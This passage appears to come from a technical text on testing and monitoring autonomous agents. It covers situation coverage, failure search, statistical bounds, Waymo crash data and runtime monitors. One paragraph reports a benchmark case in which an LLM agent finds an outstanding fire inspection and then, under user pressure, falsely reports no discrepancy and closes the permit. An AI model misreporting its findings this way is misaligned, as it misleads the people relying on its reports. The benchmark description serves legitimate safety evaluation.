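| Car reacts only to vehicles in the exact centre of the image | 51 | 54 |
| Car reacts only to vehicles that are extremely close | 37 | 40 |

Random testing produced slightly more crashes with every fault. Tahir and Alexander argue that the coverage method still gives more reliable failure rates for each arrangement, because it spreads the runs more evenly, while random testing may try one arrangement only once or twice. This is reasonable, but 100 runs spread evenly over 12 arrangements is only about eight runs each. If the car crashes in two of eight, its true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

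More recently, *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applied the idea to a drone that surveys a mine. It used five factors with two values each: whether the drone has to turn a corner, whether an obstacle is in its way, whether any point on its route is near a wall, whether the mine is lit or completely dark, and whether a person is present. This gives 32 situations, chosen from a description of the mine with thousands of combinations. The tests checked only two general rules, that the drone must never collide with anything and that it must slow down when it detects a person within a set distance.

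Proma and colleagues planted three faults, and each led to a violation. When they delayed the detection of people by three seconds, the drone failed to slow down. When they triggered a false collision warning every 20 seconds, it flew into a wall. When they changed how close it had to come to a point on its route before moving on to the next, it went off course and crashed. Because these faults were severe and the experiment included no comparison with random testing, it cannot show that covering the 32 situations helped to find them. The tests also revealed a failure that had not been planted, which is more useful. In total darkness, the drone followed its route for a while and turned a corner, then hit a bar. A tester who had not listed darkness as a value might have missed this failure.

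Alexander co-wrote all three studies, which makes the two unfavourable comparisons with random testing more credible. For now, situation coverage is more useful as a record of what the tests have left out than as a proven way to find more faults.

### How real the simulated sensors have to be

Nearly all of these tests need a simulator, and a simulator can distort the situation before the agent perceives it. Tahir and Alexander rejected simpler simulators partly because those simulators produce no realistic camera images. A tester who uses one has to give the agent a list of objects instead, so the test cannot show whether the agent would detect a pedestrian in fog. Some simulators also ignore friction. In those, a car that needs 26 m to stop on a dry road and 45 m on a wet one would seem equally safe on both.

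A collision in simulation can be hard to interpret even when the images look realistic. The test car in CARLA used a detector trained on about 350,000 real photographs. In one run in heavy rain and fog, the detector picked up the other vehicle too late and the two vehicles collided. The detector may be poor in fog, or the simulated fog may look different from real fog. Similarly, the mine drone carried a depth camera that could still detect some of its surroundings without light, so how well its collision with the bar predicts what a real drone would do depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces that camera in the dark.

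Engineers can check this by filming a scene on a test track, rebuilding it in the simulator and running the same detector on both. The results should match in average miss rate and in how many misses occur in a row. If the misses are scattered in the simulator but consecutive on the track, the simulator will make the car look much safer than it is.

How realistic a simulator must be depends on the fault the tester is looking for. The school-bus fault was in how the software interpreted a bus it had already detected, so a simulator with no images could have reproduced it. Testers can therefore look for faults in decisions with a fast, crude simulator and use a slow, realistic one only for faults in perception.

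### Searching for failures

Search concentrates tests where the agent seems close to failing, instead of spreading them out as coverage does. The tester defines a score, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian during a run. A program then repeatedly makes small changes to the situation, keeping those that reduce the distance, until the car hits someone or time runs out.

A simple search of this kind tends to find absurd failures, such as a pedestrian who leaps in front of the car at the last moment. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues first developed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, looks for the most probable failure instead. The tester supplies a probability for everything that the search program can vary at each step, such as a pedestrian's movements or the error in a sensor reading. The program tries to maximise:

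log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ) − penalty

Here p(x₁) is the probability of the event chosen at the first step, and so on. The penalty is zero if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise it is large and grows with the agent's distance from failure, so the program learns which changes bring a failure closer. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure gets the highest score.

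Suppose that in each half-second a pedestrian at the kerb stands still with probability 0.9, takes a step forward with probability 0.09, or runs with probability 0.01. The car hits her if she stands still three times and then runs, or if she steps forward three times and then stands still in the road. The first sequence has probability 0.9³ × 0.01, or about 0.0073, and the second has probability 0.09³ × 0.9, or about 0.0007. The search should therefore report the collision in which she waits and then runs, because it is more than ten times as likely as the other.

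The ranking depends on accurate probabilities, but children outside a school may run far more often than the model assumes. A search that finds no failure also proves little, because the program may have become stuck near one kind of near miss. Alexander and colleagues add that scoring difficulty requires some knowledge of what is difficult for the agent, and that a tester who knew this perfectly would already know where most of the faults are. Testers can compensate by choosing some tests for coverage, including situations that the score does not mark as dangerous. The University of York's *Situation hyperspace* (2020) describes a program that combines the two methods by tracking untried situations and searching more often near situations that made the car fail.

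Testers can also make the simulated road users seek out the encounter. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019), in *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, simulated a car driving along a straight road at 9 m/s (about 20 mph) with pedestrians on the pavements. A test counted as useful if a pedestrian entered the car's path between 12 and 21 m ahead. At less than 12 m, the car could not have stopped, so a collision would have revealed nothing about its software. They ran each kind of behaviour 1,000 times. With three pedestrians on the pavements, the results were:

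| Pedestrians' behaviour | Useful tests |
|---|---|
| Move at random | 42.7% |
| Walk along the pavement and cross at a random moment | 56.0% |
| Walk along the pavement and cross when the car comes near | 85.5% |
| The same, but only the nearest pedestrian crosses | 71.7% |

Directing the pedestrians at most doubled the share of useful tests. The advantage shrank as the number of pedestrians rose towards 20, because in a crowd someone was usually in the right place by chance. The simulated car never braked or steered, so the study shows that directing pedestrians creates more opportunities for failure, but not that it exposes more failures in a car that reacts.

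For software agents, a language model can write the situations. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides unsafe behaviour into 16 types, such as drifting away from the original task or exceeding one's authority. For each type, people wrote seven complete scenarios, and a language model used them as patterns to write 100 more. A filter removed faulty scenarios, limited repetition and kept the 60 best. Together with the seven written by people, this made 67 scenarios per type and 1,072 in all. Each scenario contains a task, simulated tools and hidden facts that make some actions unsafe. A second program plays a user who puts pressure on the agent and adapts to its actions.

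In one scenario, the agent must process a building permit. A summary states that the building has passed every inspection, but the records show that a fire inspection is still outstanding. One agent looked up the records and got the correct information but, under pressure from the simulated user, then reported finding no discrepancy and closed the permit. A tester who checked only whether the agent had looked up the records would have rated it well.

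Jia and colleagues ran 12 language-model agents through every scenario twice, once with a prompt that told the agent it was trusted and once with a warning about safety. They judged 47.1% of all runs unsafe. The figure was below 10% for the two best agents and above 80% for the worst. Scenarios with misleading information, like the building permit, had the highest rate, at 77.9%.

The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these percentages do not predict how often the agents would fail in ordinary work. The same language model wrote the scenarios, played the user and served as the main judge, so its blind spots could affect all three. Three other models gave mostly similar verdicts, which makes errors in judging less of a concern, but the tests would still miss any scenarios that the first model would never write. Even with automatic generation, people still had to list the 16 types of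 scenario, and the model only produced variations within them.

### Which tests are possible

Testers can combine these methods with tests on recorded data and in real use. The table compares them for an open environment.

| Test | Feasible? | What must be specified beforehand | How a failure is recognised | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over a complete model of the environment | No | Every possible state and event, the agent's rules and the requirement | The checker finds a sequence that breaks the requirement | The requirement holds in everything modelled |
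| Requirement-based tests | Yes | The requirements, with a situation and an expected result for each | The result differs from the expected one | The agent met the requirements in the situations tried |
| Coverage of a situation list | Yes, for single values and usually pairs | Factors, values, a criterion and general safety rules | A run breaks a safety rule | The agent was safe in at least one example of each listed combination |
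| Search | Yes, in simulation | What may vary, within what limits, and a score | A run reaches the defined failure | This search found no failure in the time it had |
| Replay of logs | Yes | Recordings with ground truth, and rules for judging plans | A belief is false or a planned action is unsafe | Beliefs and immediate plans were sound on the recorded events |
| Running silently beside a human operator | Yes, where people do the same job | Which disagreements deserve review | A reviewer finds that the agent's plan was unsafe | Reviewers found no unsafe plan during that period of work |
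| Limited operation | Yes, after the other tests | Limits on place, time and conditions, a fallback, and a rule for stopping the trial | A collision, near miss, broken rule or outside complaint | The agent was safe within those limits for that amount of use |

Only the proof in the first row cannot be achieved. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that designers cannot model aspects of the environment they don't know about. A proof is still possible for a simplified model, or for an agent's choices given its beliefs.

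Replaying recordings is inexpensive and uses real sensor data, but the agent's actions don't change what it perceives next, as they would in a *closed-loop test*. Suppose a recording shows a human driver travelling at 15 m/s who brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds and covers 24 m in that time. An agent that kept its speed would have covered 30 m, so the recorded images would then come from 6 m behind where the agent would be. From then on, the recording can't show whether the agent's choice would have led to a collision. Having the agent make plans while a human operator stays in control has the same limitation, but it adds new situations every day, including some that nobody would have listed.

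Replay could still have caught the school-bus fault. If engineers had run the August software on recordings of cars waiting for school buses, its plan to drive on would have appeared before any car moved. They would have needed enough such recordings and a rule that marked the plan as wrong. The January failure, however, depended on a live answer from a remote assistant, so Waymo would have had to test the car and the assistants together to catch it.

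Limited real-world operation includes the people and everything else that a simulator leaves out, but it exposes the public to the agent's mistakes. Jia and colleagues recommend a gradual approach for software agents. Developers would first add faulty tools and uncertainty to the simulation, then connect the agent to test copies of real applications, and finally let it do a small amount of monitored real work, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences.

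A trial like this also needs a way to detect failures that the agent does not register. If a car's software fails to recognise the stop signal on a school bus, the car's log may show an uneventful drive past a parked bus. Waymo found the first known school-bus case through its own monitoring, but cameras mounted on the buses recorded the violations that the Austin district counted.

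## Estimating how much the tests have missed

An agent that gets through thousands of test situations without failing may be safe, or it may not yet have met the situations in which it fails. Evaluators can use statistics to put an upper bound on how often such an agent is likely to fail, and to estimate how often it will meet something new. Both calculations depend on future situations resembling those in the tests.

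### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing in every encounter, and that the encounters are independent. The probability of n encounters without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Testers commonly rule out any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives satisfies:

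(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n encounters without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. On the German motorways in the study by Popov and colleagues, where hazards came about 18 seconds apart, a car would meet that many in 150 hours. Children run out from behind parked cars much less often, so a fleet could take years to meet 30,000 of those hazards.

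"95% confidence" means that an agent that fails in exactly 1 encounter in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, not that the tested agent is 95% likely to be safe. If 20 manufacturers each tested a car with that failure rate, about one of them would get a clean record by luck. An agent that fails in only 1 encounter in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000. After one failure the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 encounters in all. A team that fixes the fault and restarts the count has to apply the rule to the new count alone, and if it may restart as often as it likes, even a poor agent will eventually produce a clean run.

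### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

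That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, and the distance grows accordingly:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if similar to human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
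| Rate lower than human drivers', if truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could prove a car's safety by test driving before selling it. At the time, Google's fleet (later Waymo's) had covered about 1.3 million miles.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For injuries, the fleet has now driven farther than every distance in the table. But it covered those miles by carrying passengers, so the evidence came after the decision to release the cars.

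At the national rate from 2013, just under three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. At the current 50 million miles a quarter, it would reach 8.8 billion miles in about 43 years.

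Waymo instead combines fatal crashes with those causing serious injury, and reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. These figures imply about 3 crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. A true average as high as about 7.8 could plausibly produce a count of 3, but that would still be an 87% reduction, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The remaining doubt is about whether the comparison with human drivers is sound.

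Waymo constructed the human benchmark and raised its count of injury crashes, using a 32% correction for unreported ones. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports that the comparison leaves out motorways and does not match the time of day, and that it almost never snows where the cars operate.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of US car insurers, supports the same conclusion. IIHS decided for itself which crashes a person would probably have reported to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.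 In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. IIHS could not calculate rates for other operators because they publish little or no mileage, and it found no national rule that requires them to.

A low crash rate is also weak evidence that a car handles any particular kind of situation safely. The 23 school-bus violations that the Austin district documented hardly affect an injury rate, because the cars hit nobody. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

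### The chance of meeting something new

A different calculation estimates how often the agent will meet a kind of situation that is absent from its record. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next one was to repeat an earlier one. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and it became standard in language processing, where it is used for words that do not occur in a sample of text.

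The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next encounter will be of an unseen kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of encounters. If a tester sorts 20,000 encounters into kinds and finds 60 kinds that occurred only once, the estimate is 60/20,000, or 0.3%.

To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the 20,000 encounters at random. Its kind is missing from the other 19,999 only if that kind occurred exactly once in the whole record, which has a 60 in 20,000 chance. The next encounter is in almost the same position relative to the record, so its chance of being of a new kind is about the same.

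The estimate is nearly unbiased, which means that its errors average out to almost nothing over many samples. A tester with one sample needs to know how wrong it could be. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ:

M ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n)

Here M is the true chance of meeting an unseen kind, G is the Good–Turing estimate and n is the number of encounters. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 20,000 encounters the added term is 4.56 × √(4.09/20,000), or about 6.5%, so the upper limit is 6.8%, more than 20 times the estimate.

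The bound is loose because it holds however common or rare each kind is. The added term also depends only on the number of encounters, so it would be 6.5% even if every kind had occurred many times. Reducing it to 0.3% would take about 9.5 million encounters. A tester who wants a tighter limit usually has to assume something about how the frequencies are distributed. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) makes a similar point about the estimate itself, whose relative error is certain to approach zero as encounters accumulate only under such assumptions.

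Whether 0.3% or 6.8% of encounters are new can change a decision. Suppose the agent acts unsafely in 1 in 100 encounters of a new kind, and the limit is 10 failures per 100,000 encounters. If 0.3% of encounters are new, they cause 3 failures per 100,000, which is within the limit. If 6.8% are new, they cause 68, nearly seven times the limit. The 1 in 100 is a guess, because the agent has by definition never faced these situations.

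A tester can also restrict the estimate to the kinds that matter, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) does for a search problem. If 6 of the 60 kinds seen once were dangerous, the estimated chance of meeting a new dangerous kind is 6/20,000, or 0.03%. This figure is rough because it is based on only six cases.

### Has the fleet seen every kind?

The *coupon collector's problem* is to work out how many packets of football stickers someone has to buy to complete the set. The last few stickers take a long time to find because by then most packets contain only duplicates. If the 60 combinations of junction and road user in the earlier example were equally common, a car would need about 281 encounters on average to see them all.

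Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) use this problem in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* to decide when a company can stop collecting driving data. They sort the recorded situations into types and count how often each occurs. Then they add an imaginary type with a small probability and simulate drawing situations at random until every type has turned up, including the imaginary one. They repeat the simulation many times and find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the runs. If the company has already recorded more situations than that and has met no new type, it can stop.

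When the imaginary type had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and was the rarest, about 3,000 draws were enough. For 1 in 10,000 it took about 30,000, and for 1 in 100,000 between 299,000 and 334,000. These figures follow the 3/n rule because n encounters without seeing a type are a kind of clean record, though some figures are about a tenth too high. The number of draws was almost the same whether the list already had 15 types or 45. One list contained 15 very rare types, and there it took about 46,000 draws even when the imaginary type had a probability of 1 in 1,000. Three of the four lists were invented for the experiment, so the figures show how the method behaves but are weak evidence about real traffic.

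For one list, Hauer and colleagues calculate that 46,561 situations are enough to be 99% confident that no unseen type makes up as many as 1 in 10,000 situations. The data set has 50,000, so they draw that conclusion. Strictly, the result is that any given type that common would have had at least a 99% chance of appearing in the data. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), which applies the method to motorways, likewise calls a data set complete only for types above a chosen frequency.

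Types below that frequency can still be common together. Imagine 1,000 types that each occur once in 100,000 encounters. After 50,000 encounters, a fleet would have seen about 393 of them and missed about 607. Its list could include every type more common than 1 in 10,000, yet about 0.6% of new encounters would still be of an unseen type. A tester could detect this with the Good–Turing estimate, since about 303 types would have occurred exactly once, and 303/50,000 is about 0.6%. A tester who uses the coupon-collector method should also calculate this estimate.

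### When surprises rarely repeat

A distribution has a *heavy tail* when its rare kinds together make up a large share of the total. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argues that if surprises have such a distribution, a developer cannot make a car safe by fixing each one after it happens.

Suppose two fleets each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. In the first, the surprises come from 10 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles. After 50 million miles, about what Waymo drives in a quarter, its developers will probably have met and fixed all ten. In the second, the surprises come from 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. After the same distance, its developers will have met about 50 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. Fixing them all removes about 50 of the 10,000 kinds, so the rate of surprises falls by only 0.5%.

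Both fleets start with the same failure rate, so the 3/n rule cannot distinguish them. They differ in how often each kind of failure has occurred. Almost every kind has occurred several times in the first fleet but only once in the second. Developers who keep seeing new kinds of failure should expect little from another year of fixing them individually.

Koopman's argument is stronger against repairs that cover only the case that prompted them than against general ones. For example, making a car slow down for any large object it cannot identify is a single change that covers a mattress, a loose horse and thousands of other obstacles. How much this helps depends on whether the car can detect that it does not recognise something.

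### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that future encounters come from the same distribution as past ones. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the situations found in mountains. Smaller shifts matter too. If 300 of an agent's 30,000 clean encounters happened at night, its failure rate at night could be as high as 1% by the 3/n rule. If a fifth of its encounters in service are at night, it could fail in 0.2% of all encounters, which is 20 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that the record seemed to establish. An attacker may look for exactly the kinds of request that a software agent's tests left out, and then the record is almost no help in predicting whether the agent will handle the next request safely.

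Encounters also have to be independent. If 30,000 encounters consist of 3,000 groups of ten near-copies, such as encounters at the same junction on the same afternoon, the tester should divide 3 by 3,000 and claim only a rate below 1 in 1,000.

Estimates of unseen kinds depend on how testers divide encounters into kinds. If every difference in speed or angle makes a new kind, all 20,000 encounters are unique and the Good–Turing estimate is 100%, but it falls to zero if the only kinds are "junction" and "open road". A sensible division groups situations that the agent handles in the same way, though testers only partly know which situations those are. The sorting can also hide new kinds. One of the lists used by Hauer and colleagues was based on a study that assigned all its driving data to six types chosen by hand, so the study could not have found a seventh. Testers need an "other" category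 and someone to check what is put in it.

A software change weakens the count of failures as evidence more than the count of situations. School buses were just as common after Waymo's release of August 2025, but the cars' earlier good behaviour around them no longer counted as evidence. Strictly, n returns to zero with each release. Waymo's published record combines many versions since 2019, so a recent change may not show up in it. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes over the 220 million miles to the end of March. If the injury rate had doubled over the next 50 million miles, the combined figure would have dropped only to about 79%.

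### Counting evidence from before the tests

Few developers can collect 30,000 clean encounters for every release, and the 3/n rule leaves out evidence from proofs, simulations and experience with similar versions. Bayesian methods can include that evidence in a *prior*, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests, which is then updated with the results. But nobody can honestly specify a full prior for a new agent.

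Researchers at City, University of London, including Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to deal with this. The engineers make only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". The method then considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a claim that the rate is at most b, when the engineers began with confidence θ that it was at most a smaller rate ε, the confidence after n clean encounters is at least:

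θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This worst case puts all of the engineers' confidence exactly at ε and all of their doubt just above b, where an unsafe agent is most likely to pass the tests. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the 90% statement above, about 8,300 clean encounters raise their confidence to 95%. It takes about 17,300 if they start out 80% confident, and about 32,700 if they start out 50% confident, which is slightly more than under the 3/n rule.

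Critics object that the result depends too heavily on the first number. Raising it from 50% to 90% cuts the testing required by three-quarters, yet no experiment can confirm that 90% was right, and the people who choose it may be keen to release the product. Defenders can reply that engineers already rely on such judgements, and that stating the figure at least lets others challenge it. Others find the method too cautious because it assumes that all the remaining doubt is about values just above the limit, which hardly anyone would believe.

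"Conservative" here describes only the choice of prior. The formula still assumes independent encounters from a stable distribution, so if all 8,300 encounters took place in dry weather, the 95% figure would not apply to snow.

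## Checking the model while the agent is at work

Tests before release cannot include situations that nobody thought of, and estimates of how much the tests missed hold only while conditions resemble those recorded in testing. Some checks therefore have to run while the agent is working. A *runtime monitor* checks during operation whether the agent's situational model, or an assumption behind it, still holds. When the monitor raises an alarm, the agent switches to a *fallback*, an action for when it can no longer trust its model, such as stopping or asking a person.

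A monitor can catch errors in situations that no one thought to test, because it checks for general signs that something is wrong. For example, if a detector registers a mattress on a motorway and then loses it, a monitor that checks for objects vanishing between frames will flag the error, even if no engineer ever imagined a mattress there.

The agent and its surroundings also change after release. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, point out that certification usually assumes engineers can identify a finite set of hazards beforehand and that this set stays the same throughout the system's life. They propose giving the agent descriptions of how each of its parts should behave and of the limits within which a regulator approved it, so that it can check whether it is still within those limits. In their example, a sensor should supply 20 updates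 a second. If the rate falls to 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned, then notify the operator, change its plans or rely on other sensors. For a car approaching a pedestrian at 15 m/s on a dry road, that drop would cut the number of chances to detect her in time from 19 to 10.

Fisher and colleagues note that a sensor that sends wrong data at its normal rate is often harder to catch than one whose rate drops. To catch the error, the agent needs something to compare the data with.

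### Sensors that disagree

The simplest comparison is with another sensor. Suppose a camera and a radar both measure the distance to a pedestrian, with independent errors whose standard deviations are 0.4 m and 0.3 m. The difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a difference of 2 m would occur by chance only about once in 16,000 comparisons, so one of the sensors is probably wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, so the car should act on the shorter distance. With a third sensor, the monitor could take a majority vote.

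A monitor that makes many comparisons can raise frequent false alarms even if each one is unlikely. A car that tracks 20 objects at ten frames a second makes 200 comparisons a second. If the monitor raises an alarm at three standard deviations (1.5 m), chance alone will set it off about every two seconds. At four standard deviations, false alarms come every 79 seconds, and at five, about every two and a half hours. Real sensors produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the true intervals would be shorter. A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring several disagreements in a row, but the monitor then takes longer to report a real problem.

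Disagreement between sensors is stronger evidence that the agent's model is wrong than agreement is that it is right. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar, both will show an empty road.

### Predicting the next reading

An agent can also compare its sensor data with its own expectations. Rushby (2022), in *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception*, proposes building this check into perception. In the usual design, software detects objects in the sensor data and combines them into a model of the surroundings, but nothing checks the model. In Rushby's design, the agent uses the model to predict what the software will detect next, then uses the difference between the prediction and what is detected to correct the model. Small differences lead to small corrections, while a large one is a "surprise" that makes the agent reconsider what is going on.

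For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s might have a pedestrian in its model, standing 30 m ahead. A tenth of a second later, she should be 28.5 m away. If the detector reports 28.7 m, the agent might update its estimate to 28.6 m. If the detector reports 24 m, or no pedestrian at all, noise is probably not the cause. A van may have come between them, or the detector may have failed. Until the agent can tell which, it should keep her in the model and slow down. Keeping her there also means that a brief fault, such as a missed frame, doesn't remove her from the model.

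Rushby supports the design with an argument from theories of human perception and scientific method but reports no experiments, so how often the check would raise false alarms in traffic remains an open question. The check also misses constant errors. If a sensor places everything 2 m too far away, the model will have the same error, so each prediction will match the next reading.

### Unfamiliar inputs and strange scenes

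A neural network gives an answer for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data. To detect such images, a monitor can measure how far the network's activations for a new image lie from those for the training images. If the features are uncorrelated, a common measure is:

D = √[((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …]

Here x₁ is the new image's value for the first feature, and μ₁ and σ₁ are that feature's mean and standard deviation over the training images. An image three standard deviations from the mean on each of two features has D = √18, or about 4.2. Real monitors use many features and correct for correlations between them. The designer then sets a threshold for D, perhaps one that only 1% of familiar images exceed.

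The tester has to find out whether the monitor's alarms coincide with errors in the situational model. Testing whether the monitor can tell two collections of images apart, such as clear days and snow, is not enough, because the agent may interpret unfamiliar images correctly and still make mistakes on familiar ones. For example, the detector may find every pedestrian under a strange pink sky and miss one on an ordinary afternoon.

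This kind of monitor can also miss a strange arrangement of familiar things. A lorry carrying traffic lights contains nothing new to the detector, which may correctly identify each light, but the car makes a mistake if it then treats them as signals it must obey. A language model that accepts images can monitor for such scenes by applying general knowledge about lorries and traffic lights. The designer prompts it to describe the scene and assess whether anything there could mislead the car.

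Such a monitor may be too slow for immediate dangers. If an answer takes two seconds, a car at 15 m/s covers 30 m, which is more than the 26.25 m it needs to stop. The language model can still warn about things farther ahead while a faster monitor handles what is close. If the language model receives the detector's list of objects instead of the image, it can't catch anything the detector missed. A fair test needs strange but harmless scenes, such as a lorry carrying bicycles, as well as misleading ones, because a monitor that flags everything unusual will stop the car far too often.

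Another monitor checks whether the agent has left its operational design domain. Some limits are easy to check, such as a maximum speed or the boundary of a mapped area. Checking others depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be false. If a car may drive in light rain but not on flooded roads, and it mistakes a flood for a wet surface, the monitor will not raise an alarm. The alarm must also come early enough for the agent to respond. A taxi that needs five minutes to find a safe place to park has to react to a forecast or the first signs of a storm.

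### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Proofs over an agent's beliefs can become too large to complete. Engineers can reduce the work by assuming that certain combinations of beliefs or sequences of events never occur, but then the proof holds only while the assumptions do. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes software that turns a single written list of assumptions into both a model of the environment for the proof and a monitor for use in operation. The monitor receives every belief the agent gains or loses and every action it takes, and reports any event that the assumptions rule out.

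They first tried this on a cruise-control agent with four beliefs drawn from its sensors: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking and that the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions, the checker explored 7,378 states in about 12 minutes. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. This cut the proof to 2,947 states and four and a half minutes.

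Next, the researchers changed the program so that the driver could override the agent. The requirement was roughly that if the car had believed it was safe to accelerate, it would always eventually believe either that it was safe or that it was braking. This no longer held in general, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions could prevent the car from ever braking. The proof still succeeded under the assumption that no driver would do this. In a simulator, the researchers were able to make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor reported the broken assumption as soon as the unsafe acceleration happened. But it only recorded the violation, so preventing the crash would have required a fallback.

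The second assumption seems to be wrong even for normal driving. The agent's goal is to reach the speed limit, and it can accelerate without the driver's help, but the assumption as written excludes a car that does this. The proof therefore left out an ordinary journey. The monitor would raise an alarm the first time the car sped up to the limit on its own. The alarm would annoy a passenger, but it would help the engineers correct the list and repeat the proof.

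The other case was a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover patrolling four points on Mars. The checker ran out of memory without assumptions, but with them it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. One assumption was that the rover's mast opens whenever the agent commands it to. The researchers made the mast fail, and the monitor reported a violation when the rover began its next action without receiving the belief that the mast was open. The monitor responds only to events and has no clock, so it would not have raised an alarm if the rover had kept waiting for the mast.

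Checking an event took about 0.5 milliseconds on average for the car and 0.7 for the rover, and did not take longer as the record of events grew, so the method is fast enough to use while the agent is at work. But the monitor, like the proof, does not check whether the agent's beliefs are true. If the software wrongly reports that it is safe to accelerate, a driver who accelerates breaks no assumption, and the monitor does not raise an alert.

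### Testing the monitor

A monitor can fail to notice an error, raise a false alarm, or raise a true alarm too late, so a tester has to measure all of these. False alarms are easy to underestimate because errors are rare. Imagine a car whose situational model is wrong in 1 minute of every 1,000. Its monitor catches 95% of the wrong minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes, the results would be:

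| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Model right | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are right. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = cp / [cp + f(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of minutes in which the model is wrong, c is the share of those minutes that the monitor catches, and f is the monitor's false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct at the same catch rate, the designer would have to cut f from 1% to just under 0.1%.

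The monitor is still informative. After an alarm, the chance that the model is wrong rises from 0.1% to about 9%, and without one it falls to about 1 in 20,000. The monitor's usefulness depends on how the car responds to an alarm. If the car braked hard at every alarm, it would do so needlessly about once every 100 minutes, and other drivers might run into it. Uber responded to this problem with its one-second pause. A better-designed car might slow slightly after a single alarm and look for further evidence.

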